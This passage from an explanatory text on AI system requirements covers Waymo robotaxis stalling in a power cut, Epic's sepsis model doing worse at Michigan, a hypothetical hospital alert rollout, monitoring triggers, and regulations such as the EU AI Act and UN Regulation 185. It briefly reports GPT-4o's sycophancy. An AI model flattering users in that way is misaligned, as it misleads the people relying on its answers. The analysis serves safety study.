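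The two accounts also differ on some facts. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. But the firefighters who reached the failed electricity substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. Both accounts of those hours could be right if the car had stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four. The city admits it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks its figures are too low, because its staff were too busy to report everything.

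Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge", but there had been warnings. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. The city also argues that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are inevitable. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it began operating, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

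Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at the university, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as without power. At a 2026 city hearing, covered in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director said that cars in a marked area no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. The company thus shortened the queue partly by removing a human check. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often remote workers had prevented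 mistakes.

A requirement for the whole fleet could have caught the problem, for example that 95% of requests get an answer within 30 seconds when every traffic light in the service area is dark. Waymo could have tested this in a simulation before a real power cut. The original list may well have been adequate for a small fleet, in which case the mistake was to leave it unchanged as the fleet grew. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies update whenever they add cars or expand their service area.

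On each of the hospital's wards, a nurse who confirms an alert can reach the duty doctor within minutes. But on a busy winter night, nurses on ten wards may all call the same doctor, and testing one ward at a time would not show how long they would have to wait.

### Epic's sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, developed a sepsis alert much like the one the hospital is buying. The alert computed a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

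*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Epic had reported figures from 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63.

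At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 12% of its alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. The model would have failed both thresholds set by the hospital in the earlier example, a sensitivity of 80% and at least one correct alert in four. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one alert in 26 would be correct on a surgical ward where 2% of patients have sepsis.

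The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics.

The model did worse at a new hospital than at the original ones, but how it was measured may have mattered as much as where it was used. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the result rose from 0.63 to 0.80, which is within the range that Epic had reported. Counting late warnings can make a model look better than it is, which is why the hospital counts only alerts sent before a diagnosis.

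Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, supported this explanation in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They found that the model did about as well as a coin toss when they counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. Its later scores probably drew on signs of that suspicion, such as the tests and drugs doctors had ordered.

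Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Changing the cut-off for alerts could improve the balance between missed cases and false alerts, but it could not raise the main measure above 0.63, because that measure does not depend on the cut-off. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and that it now recommended hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

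Doctors and statisticians had long known that predictive models often do worse in new hospitals, so the general risk was foreseeable. A contextualised list would very probably have caught this failure if it had required a trial on the hospital's own records and stated when a warning still counts as early. The Michigan researchers did essentially that without new theory or equipment, but they needed data specialists and time, which many small hospitals lack. Those hospitals could instead ask for results from a similar hospital nearby, along with the exact definition of every measure.

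### How well the four categories fit

None of the cases fits neatly into one category. GPT-4o had a principle without a test, but its sycophancy also came from changes that looked good individually and did harm together. The Cruise car pulled over in a situation that nobody had listed, but it probably would have stayed where it was if either the collision software or the map had been right. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small power cuts but failed in a large one. For Epic's model, an unclear definition may explain much of the apparent difference between hospitals.

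The Cruise case also includes a failure that fits none of the four categories. The company had a written plan for responding to serious incidents that covered the situation, but staff did not follow it. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned the plan that night because it was "too manually intensive". Better wording might have helped if it had made the plan shorter, but a team could also write an excellent list of requirements and still not follow it.

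The categories are more useful as questions to ask about a draft list than as a way of sorting failures afterwards:

| Possible failure | Question for the team | What the hospital might find |
|---|---|---|
| A principle with no item | Which test would we fail if we broke this principle? | No test checks whether nurses can overrule the software without pressure from managers |
| An item that does harm in an unlisted situation | When would this safety measure be dangerous? | Passing an unanswered alert to a colleague may call that nurse away from an emergency |
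| Items that fail together | What if everyone needs this at the same time? | Ten wards depend on one duty doctor |
| A threshold that does not carry over | Where, when and how did somebody measure this? | The vendor's figure includes alerts from after treatment had begun |

These questions would take an afternoon and might well turn up something the team's earlier searches had missed. They would help little with a virus that is new to medicine.

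We cannot tell from four failures how often requirement lists fail. We would need to know how many systems had comparable lists and how many of those worked, and nobody has counted them. These cases are here because they went wrong and somebody published a detailed account. When a list prevents an accident, there is usually nothing to investigate. Many failures also go unrecorded. The Michigan hospital had researchers who could test Epic's model, but a hospital without them might have used it for years and never known how many patients it missed.

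These cases also don't show that failures usually come with a warning. All four had some kind of warning, but hindsight bias makes such warnings seem clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers may have felt that earlier models were slightly off too, and then seen no problems after release. To find out how well such impressions predict failures, the company would have to record them for every release, including the ones that turn out well.

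## Deciding to field, watching the system and revising the list

The hospital has a requirement list and test results, and somebody now has to decide whether to switch on the alerts. In the earlier example, enough of the alerts were correct on the medical ward but not on the surgical one. Suppose the trial also ran only on weekdays, so nobody knows how the alerts perform at weekends, when blood results arrive late. The hospital can start with the medical wards and leave the alerts off on the surgical ones for now.

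### Who judges the evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive that tells defence staff how to make such decisions. It has no pass mark for dependability. The more people rely on a system, the more confidence they need in it, and "risk owners", who answer for the consequences, judge whether the evidence is good enough. They do this throughout the system's life. Teams rate the ethical risk of each use by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve it:

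| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project |

A project team therefore cannot accept a large risk on other people's behalf. But the rating is based on residual risk, which the ministry assesses as if all controls "are in place and working as intended". The nurse's examination is one control on the sepsis alert. In theory it makes a false alert almost harmless, but it may not happen on a night with too few nurses. A team that assumed it always happens would give the alert a low rating, and the medical director might never see the case. It would be safer to rate the risk a second time without the control most likely to fail.

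The UK Ministry of Defence also admits that teams cannot yet meet every requirement, partly because it is still developing the tools they need. These teams must assess and manage the extra risk, and should plan how they will comply. If the problems with checking a system leave too much risk, the team must not adopt AI. Allowing teams time to comply is better than making them pretend they already do, but a plan with no date can become a permanent exemption. Suppose the vendor cannot yet show the time of each reading. The hospital could let nurses look up the times themselves for six months, and permission to use the alerts would then end unless the vendor had started showing them.

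Teams must also keep a system within limits on place, time or function. The hospital can easily limit the alerts by place, but limiting them by time is harder, because a nurse who works on Friday and Saturday could take a silent phone on Saturday as a good sign when the alerts are off. If the hospital limits the alerts to weekdays, the phones must show clearly when the alerts are off.

### Fielding as an experiment

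In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), van de Poel argues that introducing a technology people have little experience of using amounts to an experiment on society. He gives 16 conditions for doing so responsibly, based on principles from medical ethics. Some require that there be no other reasonable way to gain knowledge about the technology, and that the people in charge contain and monitor the risks, expand gradually, avoid lock-in, and be able and willing to stop. Others protect the people exposed, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

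The first of these conditions means the hospital can justify a live trial only for questions that silent running cannot answer, such as how nurses will respond to alerts. For other questions, it can run the software silently for a few months, weekends included, and compare the scores with the doctors' diagnoses. Nurses get no alerts during this time, so patients face no new risk.

The conditions about consent are hard to meet in a hospital. A feverish patient can hardly give informed consent to a software trial. Opting out would not help much either, because a nurse who relies on the alerts may watch every patient less closely, including those who have opted out. The hospital could tell patients about the trial, invite people who have survived sepsis to help review the results, and promise compensation. These measures would not amount to consent, but the hospital did not ask patients to consent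 to its old screening round either, and that round also misses people.

Expanding gradually limits the number of patients at risk. Suppose the hospital starts with two medical wards that each treat 140 patients a month, or 840 in total over three months. If the alerts harm one patient in 100, about eight people are harmed in that time, compared with 125 if the whole hospital had started at once. A small start gives much less protection against rare harm. If the alerts harm one patient in 10,000, the chance of even one case in the two wards before the hospital expands is only 8%.

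The first stage should be long enough to show the slowest effect the team is worried about, such as the gradual drop in readings. Before it begins, the hospital should write down which results would allow it to expand use and which would make it stop, because people who have worked on a project for a year will find reasons to continue.

A gradual start also puts all the early risk on the patients of two wards. The hospital could draw lots to decide the order in which wards get the alerts, as in a stepped-wedge trial. This is fairer, and the wards still waiting provide a comparison.

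### From a requirement to a trigger

Once the alerts are on, someone has to keep checking the requirements. An indicator is a number that staff track during use, and a trigger is the value at which a named person must act. Indicators can be chosen using *safety cases* for automated vehicles, the structured arguments that UL 4600 also demands. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) relays a recommendation to attach an indicator to each claim in the argument, to test whether the assumptions behind the claim hold. For example, the hospital should count nurses' readings if its argument assumes that nurses will keep taking them.

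A trigger also needs an expected value, which should come from the tests done before use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes that monitoring should give an early sign when a vehicle responds differently than expected from its approval tests.

Take one of the medical wards with 140 patients a month. About ten of them develop sepsis, and the software misses about two. The number will vary even if nothing is wrong. If missed cases are independent of each other and their average rate is constant, the probability of exactly *k* in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

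*P*(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*ᵏ / *k*!

Here *λ* is the expected number, which is 2. The probabilities of zero to five missed cases are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271, 0.180, 0.090 and 0.036. They add up to 0.983, so six or more would occur by chance in 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. If the ward counts six, the hospital has good reason to suspect that something has changed.

But a trigger that rarely gives a false alarm is also slow. Suppose the true rate doubles to four missed cases a month:

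| Missed cases that trigger a review | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the doubled rate | Extra missed patients by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7 months | 1.8 months | 4 |
| 5 or more | 19 months | 2.7 months | 5 |
| 6 or more | 5 years | 4.7 months | 9 |
| 7 or more | 18 years | 9 months | 18 |

If a review takes two doctors an afternoon, a trigger of four or five seems much better than six. That changes if the hospital has many indicators. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm each month, at least one will go off by chance in 28% of months, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

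The accuracy of the count depends on how carefully doctors search the records for missed cases, and they may search less carefully a year after the trial than during it. If they then find only half of the missed cases, a doubled rate will look the same as the old one. The expected number also has to rise in winter if the ward treats more patients. Missed cases can come in clusters, for example when the phone network fails.

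Missed cases are also a late sign, because a patient has already suffered. The hospital can add indicators that move earlier:

| Indicator | Expected | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sepsis cases per ward per month | 2 | 5 or more | The medical director orders a review within a week and can switch off the alerts |
| Share of due readings that nurses take, per ward per week | 98% | Below 95% for two weeks | The head of nursing, who restores fixed measuring rounds |
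| Share of blood results that arrive within four hours, per week | 90% | Below 80% | The laboratory manager, who warns the wards |

The second row would probably catch the quiet phone before the first did. It is there only because somebody thought of it, though.

Carmakers also use early signs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes an approach used for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre in which a customer's car brings itself to a safe state. Few of these manoeuvres end in a crash, but a rise in their number could mean that the cars are encountering situations their designers did not expect. The framework includes fleet monitoring because developers may have overlooked hazards or made assumptions that do not hold on real roads.

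The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to monitor the system's performance and surroundings, in case it is no longer working in the conditions they approved it for. They must do so at an "appropriate" rate. In its own list, the hospital has to give a specific interval, such as a week or a month.

### Four official designs

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Much of the data about the sepsis alert will be in the hospital's records, so the contract should specify which data the hospital sends to the vendor. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, to the authority of the country where they happened. Providers generally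 have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for the most widespread cases. These duties will matter in practice only when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

For medical devices, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If the software fails to warn of sepsis and a patient dies, the vendor reports under the EU's older rules on medical devices instead. Those rules also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. To detect such a rise, they need an expected rate and a trigger much like the hospital's.

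**The FDA's change control plans.** A company seeking authorisation for a medical device from the US Food and Drug Administration can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. The sepsis vendor could plan to retrain its software every year and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the current version on a fixed set of records, with no more false alerts.

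Such a plan makes it quicker to correct problems that the company expected but does little for other problems. For example, a new message about overdue readings would probably need a fresh application if the vendor had not anticipated it. The agency learns about deaths and serious injuries through separate rules, which apply to hospitals as well as manufacturers.

**The UN regulation on automated driving.** In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules approved a regulation for cars that drive themselves. It is not yet in force, because countries have six months to object, according to a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft, numbered 185, will become binding at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected this to take about a month. As Inside Global Tech's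 *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, the regulation will apply in places such as the EU and Japan, while the United States and China have only a non-binding version that they can choose to adopt.

Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. After approval, they must monitor its performance and report significant safety events to the authorities. In March, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass marks, according to a session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, so manufacturers will not have to define every trigger for a report themselves.

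Reporting an event does not fix its cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal to clarify how monitoring and reports should lead to analysis, system updates and improvements. The proposal also removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation.

**The IEEE framework and a living database.** In October 2024 the standards body of IEEE, the engineers' association, published a framework for defence systems that identifies the main points at which people make decisions, from early research to use. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) build on it in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*. They think regulating "autonomous weapons" as a class is a mistake, because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, from harmless route planning to choosing human targets. They want people to record the functions instead.

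They propose two kinds of database. The first would be public and international. Each entry would describe how a capability works, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Contributors would add to it as technology changes. The second would cover a single weapon system and would probably be secret. It has 11 fields, including the system's components, the training its users need, and the questions people should ask at each stage from design to deployment.

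Conn and colleagues use facial recognition as their example. In the public entry, they warn that an unverified match can lead soldiers to attack the wrong person. In the entry for a particular weapon, they ask whether the system can tell that its target is wounded or surrendering, and what happens when a drone has both facial recognition and good navigation. That combination could help the drone find a terrorist, but it could also help a dictator terrorise citizens. They are right that two acceptable functions can be dangerous together, and an inspector who approved each separately could miss the danger.

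Neither of the proposed databases has a field for what went wrong after fielding, which is an obvious gap if people are to learn from use. The authors do describe their categories as a starting point. An incident could still lead somebody to add a risk, but readers would not know whether that risk was a guess or had already caused a death. A date and a short description of the incident would be enough to tell them. Developers and governments are also encouraged, but not required, to pass new risks on to the public version.

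| Design | What prompts a change | Who outside the firm learns of it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, or data showing that the system no longer complies | National authorities | High-risk rules not yet in application |
| FDA change control plan | A need the company described in advance | The FDA, when it reviews the plan | In use |
| UN Regulation 185 | A significant safety event, or worse performance than expected | Authorities | Open to objections until late January 2027 |
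| Living database | A new capability, use or risk | Anyone who reads the public version | Proposal |

Somebody outside the firm needs to hear about incidents because the firm may prefer to keep quiet, as Cruise did about the dragging in most of its first meetings with officials. In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Reports to an authority may still not reach the people who could use them soonest, such as another hospital with the same software. The hospital could ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to tell every customer about a serious incident within a set number of days. Patients may hear nothing unless the hospital's rules or national law require staff to tell them.

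### How an incident becomes a list item

Suppose one of the medical wards counts six missed cases in its seventh month. The medical director asks two doctors to read the records, and they find that in four of them the patient's last readings were more than six hours old. The nurses explain that the phones had been quiet. The team checks the other ward and finds that readings are becoming less frequent there too.

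The team now has to decide how general the new item should be. A good version is "When a patient's newest readings are more than four hours old, the software tells the nurse that it cannot assess the patient." This also covers an unplugged monitor or a new shift pattern. "This ward must measure patients every four hours" would not help the other wards, and "staff must remain vigilant" is too vague to be useful. Like any other item, the new one then needs a measure, a threshold, a test population and a judge. The team should also record the incident that led to it, because otherwise someone may delete the item in three years, thinking it pointless.

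The change can cause new problems. If nurses get ten messages a night about overdue readings, they may pay less attention to real alerts. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams that update an AI system to retest its existing behaviour as well as test the new behaviour, and the hospital should likewise retest the system against its whole list. If the vendor makes the change for every customer, the other hospitals need to know why their phones have started sending new messages.

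Sometimes the doctors will find no common cause, because six missed cases can occur by chance. In that case they should record that and leave the list unchanged. After an unlucky month, the next will usually be better whatever they do, so almost any new rule will seem to have worked. A team that adds an item after every bad month will end up with a list so long that people stop reading it.

### Harm that monitoring comes too late for

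Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. With a trigger of six, the ward in the example would miss about nine extra patients before anyone noticed a doubled rate. Earlier indicators and a small start reduce this number but cannot bring it to zero. Delaying the system also harms patients. If the old screening round misses four of the ward's ten monthly sepsis cases and the alerts miss two, two more patients go without a timely warning in each month of delay. The decision to field the system therefore depends on how it compares with what the hospital does now, and a hospital cannot make that comparison if it has never counted the cases its old round misses.

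No list of indicators will include a consequence that nobody has imagined. But the hospital can compare general outcomes, such as deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay, between wards that have the alerts and wards still waiting for them. A difference would show that something is wrong before anyone knew what it was. The effect would have to be fairly large to be noticeable, since two wards see few deaths in a month. The hospital could also ask a doctor to read a random sample of records from patients who never triggered an alert, and let nurses report anything odd without first choosing a category. OpenAI's testers had a vague feeling that something was off with GPT-4o, which a form with fixed categories would probably not have captured.

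The power to withdraw a system is valuable only if people can use it. The UK Ministry of Defence orders its staff to halt a system safely when severe harm is occurring or imminent, and to take it out of use until a review if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. The hospital would find it difficult to stop the alerts safely once they had become entrenched in the way Collingridge described. Each ward could practise by working without the alerts for one week every quarter. This would take nursing time, but nurses would keep their old skills, and the hospital could see from the number of readings they took that week how much they had come to depend on the software.

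None of this helps a patient who has already died, and compensation goes to the family. When harm would be severe and irreversible, most of the protection has to come before use, from limiting where the system works and what it can do, or from not fielding it. The argument for holding back is strongest when the system cannot be withdrawn. A hospital can switch off its alerts, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.
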